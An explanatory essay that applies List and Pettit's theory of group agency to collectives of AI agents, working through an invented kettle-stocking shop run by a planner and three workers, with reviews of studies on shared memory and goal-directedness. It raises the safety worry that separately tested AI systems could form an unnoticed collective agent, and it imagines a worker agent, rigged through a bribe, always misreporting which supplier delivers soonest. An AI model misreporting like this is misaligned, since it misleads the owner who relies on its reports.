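# When a group is an agent: the conditions of representation, motivation and processing, and how they apply to AI collectives

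## What the three conditions say

Group agency is the idea that an organised collection of individuals can itself be an agent, with beliefs and goals of its own that need not match those of any member. People often talk this way, as when a newspaper reports that a company wants to enter the Indian market, or that one government thinks another is bluffing. Sometimes this is only shorthand for what certain managers or ministers want and think. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that it can also be literally true, and most later writers on the subject respond to the version of this view in their book *Group Agency* (2011). List and Pettit first set out what any agent must have, then ask whether a company, a court or a church could have it too.

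Researchers now ask the same question about groups of AI systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June, describes four possible routes from roughly human-level AI to AI that outperforms large human organisations. One is many AI agents working together. Genewein and colleagues suggest that these agents could form "Group Agents", such as fully automated corporations, whose beliefs and goals differ from those of their members. Someone might design such a group deliberately, or it might emerge from a market in AI services. The passage is a tentative forecast that uses List and Pettit's terms without applying them to any particular system.

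*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) is motivated by the safety concern that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a collective agent with capabilities and goals that none of them has alone. If that can happen, a developer who tests each system separately could pass all of them and still miss the collective agent. To find out whether it can happen, we need to know what counts as a collective agent.

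### The conditions and a cup of tea

The most compact statement comes from List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An intentional agent is an entity, placed in some environment, that meets at least three conditions:

1. It has representational states, "which encode its 'beliefs' about how things are".
2. It has motivational states, which encode its "desires" or "goals", that is, how "it would like things to be".
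3. It is able to deal with its surroundings "on the basis of these states", pursuing its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The third can be called the processing condition because the 2011 book describes a capacity to process the other two kinds of state into action. Pauer-Studer (2016), in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, reports that the book treats the three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. List makes the same claim when he writes that to be an agent is to satisfy these conditions, although his phrase "at least three", a page earlier, sounds more guarded.

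List gives the example of going to the kitchen for tea because he believes there is tea there and wants to drink some. Both states are necessary, since wanting tea without knowing where to find any would give him no reason to head for the kitchen in particular, and he wouldn't go for tea he didn't want even if he knew where it was. Together, the belief and the desire explain why he goes and show that going is reasonable for someone who has them. Philosophers call this pattern belief–desire agency, and List traces it to David Hume.

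Beliefs and desires differ in what happens when they fail to match the world. Suppose the tea drinker looks in the tin and finds it empty. She stops believing there is tea in it, but she still wants tea and may go to the shop for some. So a representational state changes with the evidence, while a motivational state prompts action to fulfil it when it is unfulfilled. A state's content alone does not show which kind it is. Pauer-Studer notes that List and Pettit treat each state as a pair, an attitude and its object. "There is tea in the tin" could be the object of a belief or a desire.

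List puts "beliefs" and "desires" in quotation marks, and he requires very little for a state to count as either. The three conditions don't require an agent to have hopes, fears or subconscious states, as human beings do, or to reason about what it ought to do, as adults can. They also don't require it to be conversable, meaning able to state its attitudes with authority and answer for its commitments.

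### The robot at the table

Even a simple machine can meet the three conditions. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) returns to an example from the 2011 book of a robot whose only goal is to keep the objects on a table top upright. Its receptors scan the glasses, cups and bottles on the table. When it finds a bottle on its side, it wheels over to the bottle, grasps it and levers it up.

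The representation is whatever changes inside the robot when a bottle falls over. It counts as a representation because the receptors set it, so it varies with where the bottle is and how it lies, and because it then steers the wheels and the gripper. A dent that a falling bottle leaves in the robot's casing also carries information about the bottle, in a way, but it represents nothing *for the robot* because the robot does nothing with it.

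The goal is harder to point to, because the program may have no line that reads "bottles upright". We can ascribe that goal to the robot because it acts when a bottle has fallen and rests when the bottles are standing. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, describes the obvious test, with cylinders in place of bottles. An onlooker who suspects that the robot's goal is to keep cylinders upright knocks one over and waits to see whether the robot picks it up.

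The robot can make mistakes and still count as an agent, because Pettit asks only for reliability under normal circumstances. Odd lighting may make a standing bottle look fallen, which is a failure in forming beliefs, or the robot may knock a bottle at the table's edge to the floor, which is a failure in acting on them.

Reliability has to survive two sorts of change, though. The first is change in the system's circumstances. If someone puts a heavy jug where the bottle was, or moves the bottle to the far end of the table, the robot has to move quite differently to get the same result. If it succeeds, its behaviour has situational robustness. (Pettit calls the capacity behind this "purposive flexibility".) The second is change in the parts that realise the system's states. An engineer might replace the camera with a sonar sensor, or rewrite the software so that it stores positions in another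 format. If the robot goes on righting bottles, its behaviour has internal robustness.

For a group, those parts are mostly people, who may leave. Pettit therefore expects a company or a church to keep updating its attitudes to suit its circumstances, and to do so reliably despite changes "in or of its personnel". Shussett, in the encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* (2024), finds a related distinction in the 2011 book between a mere collection of people, which becomes a different collection when anyone leaves, and a group proper, which can keep its identity when its members change.

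### Why the material does not matter

The account of the robot deliberately doesn't depend on what the robot is made of. It rests on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a goal because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. In *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), Moen explains how this applies to groups. If an event in a brain does a certain job for a human mind, and a human action does the same job within the structure of a group, then both fall under the same description despite their physical differences.

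Functionalists have a technique for describing such a job without using the word "belief". Strohmaier applies it to the belief that it is raining. A first attempt might be "there is some state *x* that responds appropriately to evidence of rain and, together with the desire to stay dry, leads to carrying an umbrella". This still mentions a desire, so the desire is replaced by a second state *y* that joins with *x* to produce umbrella-carrying, and so on through the whole web of attitudes. The finished sentence, called a Ramsey sentence after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, replaces every mental word with a variable and a description of what the state does. Neurons can fill these roles, and so could the minutes of a board meeting, if people wrote them in response to evidence and then acted on them.

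List counts at least three kinds of "hardware" for agency: biological in humans and other animals, electronic in robots and AI systems, and social in organised groups. He even describes group agents as special cases of AI systems, ones whose hardware is social. The comparison has some merit, since a company's procedures for gathering reports, weighing them and settling on a policy resemble a program, with employees as the hardware. An AI collective is a group of AI systems that work together under some organisation. It mixes two of List's categories, because its members are electronic but their organisation is what he calls social. On a functionalist view, this mixture doesn't prevent the collective from being an agent.

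Pauer-Studer grants that the functional account explains the robot's movements, but she denies that the robot is an agent in the full sense and says it has beliefs and desires only metaphorically. She thinks an agent must also reflect on whether a desire gives it a reason to act, and she complains that List and Pettit add this kind of reflection later without connecting it to the functional core. Accepting her point would mean adding a fourth condition. Anyone who keeps to three must accept that the robot is an agent, though a very modest one.

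Under functionalism, not every gathering is an agent. List gives the example of pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, where ascribing a goal to the whole collection explains nothing. Joint action comes closer to group agency, as when workers go on strike together or villagers cooperate to provide a public good. The participants may share intentions, but List locates the agency in the individuals. Pettit takes the same view of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child, since they act together without forming a further agent. A group agent may rely on a great deal of joint action, but it also needs an organisation that forms and updates attitudes for the group as a whole. This is difficult partly because majority voting on connected questions can produce inconsistent answers even when each voter is consistent (the discursive dilemma).

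List allows for deep and lasting conflict among the members of a group agent, as long as we still have to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does. He also observes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have mostly looked at how the agents interact, and less at whether the system as a whole is an agent.

### A collective that keeps stock

An invented online shop that sells kitchenware can serve as an example. Its owner has set a minimum and a maximum stock level for every product, such as 40 and 120 for kettles. Four AI systems manage the stock. One, the planner, divides up the task and instructs the other three, the workers. The first worker reads sales records and warehouse scans, the second collects prices and delivery times from suppliers, and the third places, changes and cancels orders. All four read from and write to a shared memory, which holds the current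 counts, the set levels, the open orders and any notes the systems have left for one another.

Suppose the stock of kettles drops to 35. The first worker writes the new count into the shared memory. The planner reads it, compares it with the lower level of 40 and asks the second worker which supplier can deliver soonest. It then tells the third worker to order 60 kettles from that supplier. When they arrive, the count is 95 minus any kettles sold in the meantime, and no further action on kettles is needed.

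This case clearly resembles the robot. The entry "35" is a candidate for a representational state, the band from 40 to 120 for a motivational state, and the round of reading, comparing and instructing for the processing. We can also ask about robustness, such as whether the stock would stay within that band if the main supplier went bankrupt or if the owner replaced the first worker with a different company's model.

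But they are only candidates. A number in a file might be a mere record, like the dent in the robot's casing. The owner set the levels, which may or may not prevent them from being the collective's own goals. The planner might be making all the decisions, in which case the agent is the planner rather than the collective. Even if each of the four systems met the three conditions individually, that would not settle whether the collective does.

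### Evidence of agency, or agency itself?

Suppose someone watches the collective for a year and can predict its orders very well by treating it as an agent that wants to keep its stock within certain levels. Readers disagree about whether List and Pettit would say the observer has shown that the collective is an agent or has only found a good reason to think so.

The disagreement goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who coined the phrase "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. One of his favourite examples, which Moen retells, is the chess computer. Nobody could predict its next move by inspecting its physical components, but a decent player often can by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. Interpretivists hold that having a mind is nothing more than being predictable in this way. In Strohmaier's formulation,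 an entity has beliefs and desires if and only if an idealised interpreter, who knows all the facts about its behaviour, would successfully predict that behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

Strohmaier and Moen both count List and Pettit as interpretivists, and there is good textual support for this. In their 2011 book, List and Pettit explicitly adopt Dennett's stance. They also treat a system's make-up as only indirect evidence of how the system will perform, and say that the performance itself should "dictate the representations and motivations we ascribe to the agent". They call their view functionalist too, which Strohmaier attributes to their using the word unusually broadly, without committing themselves to any inner states.

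In his 2021 paper, by contrast, List describes Dennett's view as interpretivist and prefers "a stronger realist account", on which being interpretable as an agent is only evidence of agency. Satisfying the three conditions is what makes something an agent. List's argument that some groups really satisfy them has two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of the behaviour of firms and states without treating them as agents, as in the economic theory of the firm and game-theoretic models of the Cold War. The second is that if explaining a thing's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, that is a provisional reason to believe it has the property, just as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, accordingly presents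 List's view as a realist claim. Both classifications are probably right about the texts they rest on, since List wrote the later paper alone.

Work on AI collectives can proceed under either reading. Jørgensen and colleagues choose the outward one. They ascribe collective agency to a group when its behaviour can be predicted by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed, though they do not claim that this covers everything philosophers mean by the term. Their simplest example is the actor-critic, a common design for learning systems. The actor learns to pick actions that the critic will score highly, and the critic learns only to predict rewards accurately. The system as a whole behaves as if it were maximising reward, although neither part is doing so.

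The two readings will usually agree about the stock-keepers. They differ over how to treat what lies inside the collective, and a group has no physical boundary, such as a skull, to mark where its inside begins. Strohmaier suggests that a member's behaviour belongs to the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group. By that rule, an order to a kettle supplier is outward behaviour, while the planner's instructions and the entries in the shared memory are inner workings. An interpretivist may treat these inner workings as clues at best. A realist who follows List has to ask whether any of them functions as a belief or a goal.

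Strohmaier thinks the difference can decide cases. His argument against interpretivism relies on groups that always have exactly the same members. The outward behaviour of two such groups overlaps, so an outside interpreter may be unable to tell which group wanted what, although the members know in which capacity they took each decision. AI collectives could easily be like this. The same planner and three workers might also keep stock for a second shop, using a second shared memory, and buy kettles for both shops in a single order. The order would not show which collective had run short, and one would have to read the memories to find out.

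## When stored information counts as the group's belief

Reading the two memories would show which shop had run short of kettles only if each collective believes the entries in its memory. Files also hold a lot that nobody believes, such as last year's prices or a count that someone once typed in and no one uses.

On Pettit's account, a state represents that something is so only if evidence for it produces the state, evidence against it removes the state, and the state guides behaviour while it lasts. The robot at the table has states that meet these conditions. A state must also carry enough detail for the job. The robot could not work out where to go or how to grip from a lamp that lit up whenever something fell over.

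Suppose the entry for kettles in the shop's shared memory is 40. The entry would fail the test for belief if the software had filled in 40, the minimum, when the owner added kettles to the catalogue, because no evidence about kettles would have produced it. It would also fail if the first worker had counted 40 kettles but the system had no way to overwrite a count, or if the planner ordered kettles every Monday whatever the entry was, so that the entry guided nothing. In each case, the file would look the same as it would if the entry were a belief.

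### One worker has seen the shelf

Saying that a collective "has" some information can mean that one member has it, that it is in a record the members share, or that the collective itself believes it. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List draws a related distinction. An aggregate attitude summarises what the members think, for example by majority, and a pollster can work one out for people who have never met. A common attitude is one that every member holds and believes the others hold, with every member also believing that the others believe this, and so on. Only a corporate attitude belongs to the collective as an agent, as a person's belief belongs to the person and not to a particular set of neurons.

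A record is none of these. A shared memory doesn't guarantee even a common attitude, because each of the four stock-keepers could read the entry for kettles without knowing whether the others had.

Suppose the entry is 40 kettles but the shelf holds 12. The planner orders nothing, because 40 is still within the band the owner set. Then the first worker opens a new warehouse scan and sees the 12 kettles. The collective may still believe that there are 40, since beliefs can be false and the entry may have come from an honest count last week. Whether the entry was a belief depends on what the collective is disposed to do with the new evidence.

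If the stored figure of 40 was the collective's belief, the collective should now discard it and act differently. The first worker writes 12 into the memory, the planner reads it, and the third worker orders at least 28 kettles to reach the minimum of 40 and at most 108 to stay within the maximum of 120.

The first worker might instead report only that it has checked the scans, without telling anyone what it found. If it regularly did this, the entry would be a mere record and not the collective's belief. Or the worker might write down 12 while the planner keeps using a copy of the count that it made that morning. The entry would then be correct but would not guide what the collective does. In a stranger case, the first worker messages the third directly, and 83 kettles arrive while the entry stays at 40. The collective has acted as if it believed there were 12, but the message guided its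 action and the shared memory played no part.

One episode isn't enough to decide, because Pettit requires reliability and even a careful person sometimes overlooks a number. An auditor would have to change the scans for many products and see how often the entries and orders changed to match.

### How often the news gets through

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, ran a similar audit on teams of a lead and several workers, much like the planner and its workers. They used 11 tasks in which an AI system reviews a company's documents and reports warning signs, and planted 73 conflicts in the documents by changing a number in some places but not others. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice under each of three arrangements. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, the lead had to delegate all reading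 of the sources to workers, each with their own share of the documents. In the third, the lead could read, delegate, or do both.

When delegation was compulsory, the workers together read both conflicting numbers in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for the single agent. Yet the final reports flagged only 13.2% of conflicts, compared with 16.2% for the single agent. Most of the loss happened when workers reported to the lead. Of the 301 pairs the workers had read, only 106 reached the lead with both numbers. Optional delegation led to the most conflicts being flagged, at 24.2%.

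Even when the lead received both conflicting numbers, it often missed the conflict. Its report flagged 72.2% of conflicts when one worker had supplied both numbers, but only 17.1% when the numbers came from different workers. The second figure comes from only 35 cases, and a worker who passes on both numbers has probably already noticed the conflict. The split conflicts were not much harder in themselves, though, since the single agent flagged 28.6% of them and 33.3% of the others. By an aggregate standard, these teams had the evidence in more than two thirds of cases, but by Pettit's test they rarely believed that the documents conflicted.

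Human groups have a similar weakness. *Consilience* (2026) recounts decades of experiments on "hidden profiles", in which the facts everyone shares favour a poor option and the facts that would reveal the right one are scattered among the members. People tend to mention and repeat what several of them already know. Li, Naito and Shirado gave such tasks to groups of four GPT-4.1 agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). Each agent received seven shared facts and one of its own. Before discussion, accuracy was 0.8%, compared with 73.3% for agents that had all the facts. Discussion could in principle have closed that gap, but the agents mostly converged on the shared facts and failed to share their private ones. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but Zhang and colleagues' results from November 2026 suggest that newer ones still lose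 information between members.

### A lenient and a strict reading

On a lenient reading, an entry in a file counts as the group's belief if members read the file and act on it. A strict reading also requires that the collective revise the entry in response to evidence, that the entry be connected to other entries, and that it be available to every member that acts.

List's definition of an agent favours a lenient reading of when stored information counts as a group's belief. It sets no minimum complexity for beliefs, and he accepts that a thermostat might qualify as a trivial agent. Interpretivists also have reason to be lenient, because they care whether ascribing the belief predicts behaviour, not how the file works. But the lenient reading is too weak as it stands. Even a thermostat's reading changes with the temperature, while a file that members follow and never correct stays the same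 whatever happens, so it fails the part of Pettit's test that concerns evidence against a belief.

The demand for connection has support from functionalism, which defines a belief partly by its relations to other states. If 12 replaces 40, a note that the shop can promise kettles for a large wedding order should come into question as well. A count that changed without ever affecting such a note would play only a small part of a belief's role. (How many clashes between entries an agent can tolerate is a separate question.)

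The case for requiring availability is weaker, since it seems enough for the entry to influence every member whose action depends on it. The requirement rests on the idea that a corporate attitude belongs to the whole collective. If only the planner could open the file, the belief might be just the planner's. But the third worker can place a correct order without seeing the count, provided that the planner's instruction reflects it. In the tea example, too, the belief about the tin has to guide the hand, but the hand doesn't need access to the belief.

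Revision can fail simply because a filter mistakes a correction for a duplicate. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service built by the company where several of them work. They submitted 400 statements in contradictory pairs, and a filter meant to keep out duplicates rejected 206 of them. In the 90 of 200 trials where both statements got in, the service correctly marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. Some rejections came from repetitive wording in the test, so the true rate is uncertain. In the shop, a correction reading "Kettles in stock: 12" looks almost the same as the older entry, "Kettles in stock: 40", so the filter could reject the correction and leave the 40 in place.

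The same service did well on availability. Agents allowed to see a new entry found it in 117 of 120 attempts. In the other three, the search had probably ranked similar entries above it. A stored entry can therefore be unavailable when a member needs it.

Connection looks like the hardest demand to meet. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which later information undermines something that an AI agent has stored about its user. They tested whether the agent recognises that the old memory is outdated, resists a question that assumes the old state still holds, and uses the new state without prompting. The best model they tested in May 2026 scored 55.2%. Models often retrieved the update but failed to act on it, and they had trouble recognising that a change in one fact should cast doubt on related ones. None of the agents shared its memory with others, so sharing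 can't be the cause of these failures.

Sharing a memory among agents raises further problems. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (March 2026) distinguishes the question of when one agent's entry becomes visible to the others from that of how a reader should reconcile entries that conflict or are out of date. The paper found no formal definition of consistency for such memories. The survey *Always-On Agents* (June 2026) describes a first machine-checked definition and warns that stale or corrupt entries spread from agent to agent through the shared store.

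### Can a sentence in a file be a belief?

So far, the entry has only needed to play the right role to count as a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that text files already play this role in what they call language agents. A language agent is a program that combines a large language model, which by itself only produces text in response to text, with files where the agent keeps its observations, goals and plans in ordinary English.

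Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Everything a resident observes goes into a file called the memory stream. The stream soon grows long, so the language model scores the memories for importance and selects those relevant to the present situation. It then draws general conclusions from them, for example about the resident's relationships, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. The conclusions and plans go into the stream too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a resident believes something when its stream contains a sentence with that content.

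Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check this proposal against the main theories of belief. Some philosophers hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The residents have such dispositions, and an interpreter can make sense of their behaviour by ascribing beliefs to them. Others require an inner representation, and for this view they use conditions from Jerry Fodor. The state must be capable of being true or false, it must have causal powers, and everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires must largely hold of the system. An English sentence in the stream can be true or false, and its presence changes what the resident does.

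Some theories tie belief to conscious experience, and on one of these a language agent without experience would be a borderline case of a believer. Psychofunctionalists, who define belief by the role it has in the detailed science of human cognition, may deny that language agents have beliefs, because the agents' internal workings are so unlike those of a human mind.

Pettit's test raises a further difficulty. In the architecture that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, sentences enter the stream and are never removed. A resident who saw the café open on Monday and closed on Tuesday has both sentences stored. If the model selects the later one and acts on it, the resident surely believes that the café is closed. The belief would then consist of the sentence together with the model's tendency to select and use it, and a sentence that the model never selects would be only a record.

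Nothing in the argument seems to require that only one agent read the file, so it might extend to a shared memory. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would not extend it to groups. They compare a corporation to a marionette, whose every movement we explain by what the puppeteer thinks about that movement. If Microsoft sues Google, some lawyer files the papers, and we explain the filing by the lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. They therefore call Microsoft's beliefs a useful fiction. The third worker likewise knows that it is ordering kettles for the shop, so the stock-keepers would fail the same condition. But almost any group acts through members who know what they are doing on its behalf, so this condition rules out nearly all group agents, regardless of what information they store.

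Another objection is that "Kettles: 40" does nothing until a model reads it, and the model interprets it anew each time. The first worker may have meant kettles on the shelf, while the planner takes the number to exclude those that customers have reserved. If the interpretation varies, it is hard to say what the entry represents for the collective.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) gives some idea of how much models' reliance on old notes can vary. The study tested four small Qwen3 models on tasks such as booking a room, where a current calendar entry named the right room and an old note named another. The largest model always ignored a plain old note, but always followed it in the version that did most to make the note look current. That is partly reasonable, since a later date is normally evidence that a note is current. The order of the texts also mattered, although it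 is no evidence of which one is current. Placing the old note first made the smallest model follow it 22 percentage points more often, and the two largest 14 and 11 points less often. These models are tiny by current standards, and frontier models may well be steadier.

A functionalist can reply that the belief is the entry as members normally interpret it. Human recall also involves some reconstruction, and we don't conclude that people have no lasting beliefs. The reply works only where members' interpretations are stable, so the objection is stronger the more they vary.

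The entry may also get its meaning only from human readers. Philosophers call this derived intentionality and contrast it with the meaning that thoughts have in their own right. The word "milk" on a shopping list, for example, means milk because somebody uses it that way. In the shop, though, the count would still follow the scans and determine the orders if the four systems wrote it in a private code that no person could read. Human language explains how the models came to use "12" as they do, but on a functionalist view it doesn't follow that the collective's use of the entry depends on us now. This won't persuade someone who thinks that no computer state ever has meaning of its own, but that objection applies to electronic agents in general.

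### Rupert's demand

In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, Rupert (2019) asks whether "belief" names the same kind of thing in groups as in people, and he thinks a roughly similar role is not enough to show this. List argues that we should accept group agents because social science can't explain firms and states without them. Rupert replies that this doesn't settle the question, because one word can cover different kinds of thing, as "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. He thinks functionalism even makes List's case harder, because a human belief has its place in a vast network of perception, memory, hope, fear and inference, and a theory of courts or companies is likely to match only parts of that network.

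Rupert's own standard is that two things belong to one kind if modest changes to our best model of the first give us our best model of the second. The equation for an ideal pendulum, with added terms for friction and an outside push, describes many other systems, which is good evidence that they are all harmonic oscillators. The starting model for cognition has to be the human one. Rupert thinks the central feature of human cognition is a lasting set of mechanisms that work together in changing combinations to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour.

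He proposes to measure this with conditional probabilities. When someone walks around obstacles, the probability that the visual system is detecting edges, given that it is working out shapes from shading, is close to 1. The probability that it is working out shapes from shading, given only that a certain mechanism for controlling movement is active, is lower, because people also cross familiar rooms in the dark. We would calculate these probabilities for every combination of mechanisms and every kind of behaviour. The mechanisms that appear repeatedly in the high-probability combinations form the cognitive system, while a tool that helps with only one task does not count as part of it.

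The shop's shared memory might score well on the first half of this, since almost everything the workers do passes through it. But the measure presupposes a wide range of intelligent behaviour, and this collective only keeps stock. Rupert observes that a person is more flexible than any part of their brain, whereas a group is usually less flexible than its members. His examples of narrow AI, such as chess and Go programs, are now dated, but progress since then sharpens the contrast for AI collectives, because any of the four stock-keepers could probably draft a contract or repair a program. A collective that did many kinds of work through one memory would be a better candidate.

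He also objects that group beliefs are superfluous. Suppose every judge on an appeal court votes to uphold a conviction, although none of them believes the defendant is guilty. One votes out of respect for precedent, and another because she fears a riot. The judges' own reasons explain the decision, and attributing a belief to the court itself adds nothing to the explanation.

This argument fits an AI collective less well, because its members may keep nothing in mind between tasks. The count of kettles might exist only in the shared memory overnight, and any explanation of the morning's order would have to include it. Rupert could accept that the file is a cause but deny that it is a cognitive state, as he presumably would for a sheet of paper in a court's archive. He thinks the prospects for real group cognition are poor, but if it turns out that only systems with the kind of integration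 he describes can behave flexibly, he thinks it would be worth looking for that integration in groups.

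## Whether a goal set from outside can be the group's own

The stock-keeping collective orders more kettles when it believes it has only 12, because it has to keep a minimum number in stock. The shop's owner chose that minimum, and the four AI systems had no say in it. So even if the count in the shared memory is the collective's own belief, the goal of keeping to the minimum might be only the owner's.

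An unfulfilled goal should prompt an action that depends on what the system believes about the means of achieving it. With 12 kettles in stock and a minimum of 40, the third worker would normally order from the usual supplier. If the second worker finds that this supplier has run out, the third should order from another one. If the second worker finds that 50 kettles from a forgotten order will arrive tomorrow, nobody needs to order anything. The same goal leads to different behaviour because the beliefs differ. An auditor could also check what happens when the goal changes but the beliefs don't. If there are 50 kettles in stock and the owner raises the minimum from 40 to 60, the collective should start ordering.

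Simple devices fail this test. An alarm clock rings at seven even if its owner is already up, so it doesn't have the goal of waking anyone. A script that orders from one supplier whenever stock drops below 40 does better, but if the supplier closes down, the script will keep sending it orders while the stock runs out. Pettit similarly doesn't count the sunflower as an agent, because although it reliably turns to face the sun, it copes with only one narrow kind of change.

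The test doesn't depend on where the goal came from. List and Pettit count the robot at the table as an agent even though engineers gave it its goal. A fox didn't choose to want food either. Pettit thinks agents usually pursue their goals because something selected or designed them to do so, or to follow procedures that identify the goals.

### Four things "its own goal" can mean

Someone who doubts that a goal is a system's own may be asking who caused it, what now implements it, who can change it, or whether the system can assess it.

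The owner set the goal of keeping between 40 and 120 kettles in stock. She may have taken the numbers from last year's sales or from a friend in the trade, so she may not be the goal's original cause. The developers who trained the four models also contributed, since models that ignored instructions would not have acted on her numbers.

Whoever set the goal, the collective now realises it if the levels are in the shared memory and the planner regularly compares the counts with them and acts on any shortfall. If the owner kept the levels in a notebook and phoned the planner whenever something ran low, the goal would be in her and not in the collective. If only the planner had the levels, the goal might be only the planner's. But no single member has to contain the goal, just as neither part of an actor-critic system maximises reward by itself.

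Researchers have also begun to look for goals inside single models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a text grid. They trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map that included the model's position and the goal square. The model's activity preserved more of the layout and of its longer plans before it reasoned about a move, and had more to do with the next step afterwards.

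The model's moves broadly fitted this map. But a map of where the goal square lies is a belief, and a model trying to avoid the square could have the same map. Finding the motivation also requires observing how the model uses the map, so Arghal and colleagues combined the probes with tests of behaviour.

Goals also differ in who can change them. The robot's goal is built in, so changing it means rewriting the program. The shop's levels are an assigned goal, and the owner can type in new ones. She might also let the planner adjust them. If kettles sold out twice in November, the planner could raise the minimum to 60 before Christmas. That would be a self-revised goal, but the planner would be revising it to serve another goal, such as never disappointing a customer, which somebody probably assigned too. Being able to change a goal also doesn't make it yours. A doctor may have a drug that removes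 a smoker's desire for cigarettes, but until the smoker takes it, the desire is still the smoker's.

Finally, a system might assess a goal without changing it. The planner could write to the owner that 40 kettles tie up too much money, and still keep 40 in stock. Such assessment is close to the reflection that Pauer-Studer requires of a full agent. It is also relevant to whether a group is a person, but it isn't one of List and Pettit's three conditions for agency.

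The conditions for agency require a motivational state to be a state of the system that acts, so whether a group meets them depends on which system now realises the goal. Much of the case against goals set from outside is about other questions, such as how free the system is, who controls it and who should answer for what it does.

### Puppets and engineered values

In other work, Pettit does make an exception for systems whose behaviour someone has rigged from outside. The standard example, from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, is a human-looking body whose movements a computer on Mars controls by radio. An observer could predict the body's behaviour very well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but nothing inside it works out what to do. Unlike the puppeteers of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's corporate marionette, who were members of the corporation, the computer is outside the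 system it controls. Even someone who accepts group agents can therefore deny that this body is an agent.

Pettit's exception covers steering from outside, which is much more than supplying a goal. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2016) objects to supplied goals as well. It starts from a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy all day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but, after years of reflection, cares more about other things. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life on reflection. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since their minds are now alike in every relevant way, autonomy must depend partly on how people acquired their values.

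Mele calls a desire or value compelled if the person cannot get rid of it and did not arrange this herself. The brainwashers bypassed values that Beth already had, and a new robot has none to bypass, but Mele also applies the idea to a creature that a devil makes with such desires already in place. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in that position. A robot may learn things its designers never foresaw, but without some initial objective, such as a reward function to maximise, it would have no motive to learn or do anything. The designers chose that objective, and the robot cannot get rid of it.

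One objection is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who takes over his father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later gives those values up to become a peace activist, and they question whether a robot could ever do the same. But they also say that the source of compulsion need not be an agent, which weakens this answer. Evolution could then compel a desire as an engineer can, and people who cannot stop wanting to avoid pain would have at least one compelled desire. People would differ from robots only in degree, by how many of their values they can revise. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though how hard it is to build one depends on the theory.

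Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right, the goal can still be the robot's own in the sense List and Pettit need. Hakli and Mäkelä allow robots, for the sake of argument, every capacity a moral agent requires, and deny only that this would make robots autonomous and responsible. Their argument depends on the reward function being one of the robot's desires, since otherwise it couldn't be a compelled desire.

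In the shop, the models' tendency to follow instructions at all is a better example of compulsion than the kettle levels. Their developers trained this tendency into them, and the models can't easily train it away, whereas the owner might let the planner revise the kettle levels.

Human groups seem to have the same problem, since founders give a company or a university its goals. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) compares design to covert manipulation and concludes that machines are not responsible for their actions. Courtenage exempts companies because their choices depend on human members. The stock-keepers have no human members, so this exemption wouldn't cover them. But he also allows that a machine might be free enough if its design were sufficiently abstract. "Keep customers supplied" would leave the collective more freedom than "keep 40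 to 120 kettles", though both goals come from outside.

Hakli and Mäkelä take a stricter view of groups. They hold that a group's purpose is the one its members created it for, and that the members remain in control throughout. They contrast this with robots, which can eventually act without continuous human control. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they also argue that people and robots cannot together form a morally responsible agent. An AI collective doesn't quite fit their account of either groups or robots, because its members carry out everything it does but didn't give it its purpose.

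Philosophers also worry about goals from outside because people use groups as tools. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, observes that people create groups for a purpose and redesign them, split them up or close them down if they don't serve that purpose. He thinks that a theory like List and Pettit's can explain a group's motivated activity but not its will, which is what we care about when we hold it responsible, and that such theories have trouble with cases where members hijack a group for their own ends.

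Suppose a kettle maker has bribed the second worker's developer, so the worker always reports that this maker delivers soonest. The collective orders kettles because of the stock levels, but the bribe determines whose kettles it orders. It would be odd to say that the collective wanted to enrich the maker.

Altner requires that a group be able to make sense of its own actions, but not that it invent its own purposes. He thinks a group makes sense of its actions through an identity that rests on social practices extending beyond the group. So even on this stricter account, a group can get its goal from outside and still have a will of its own.

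### Parents and charters

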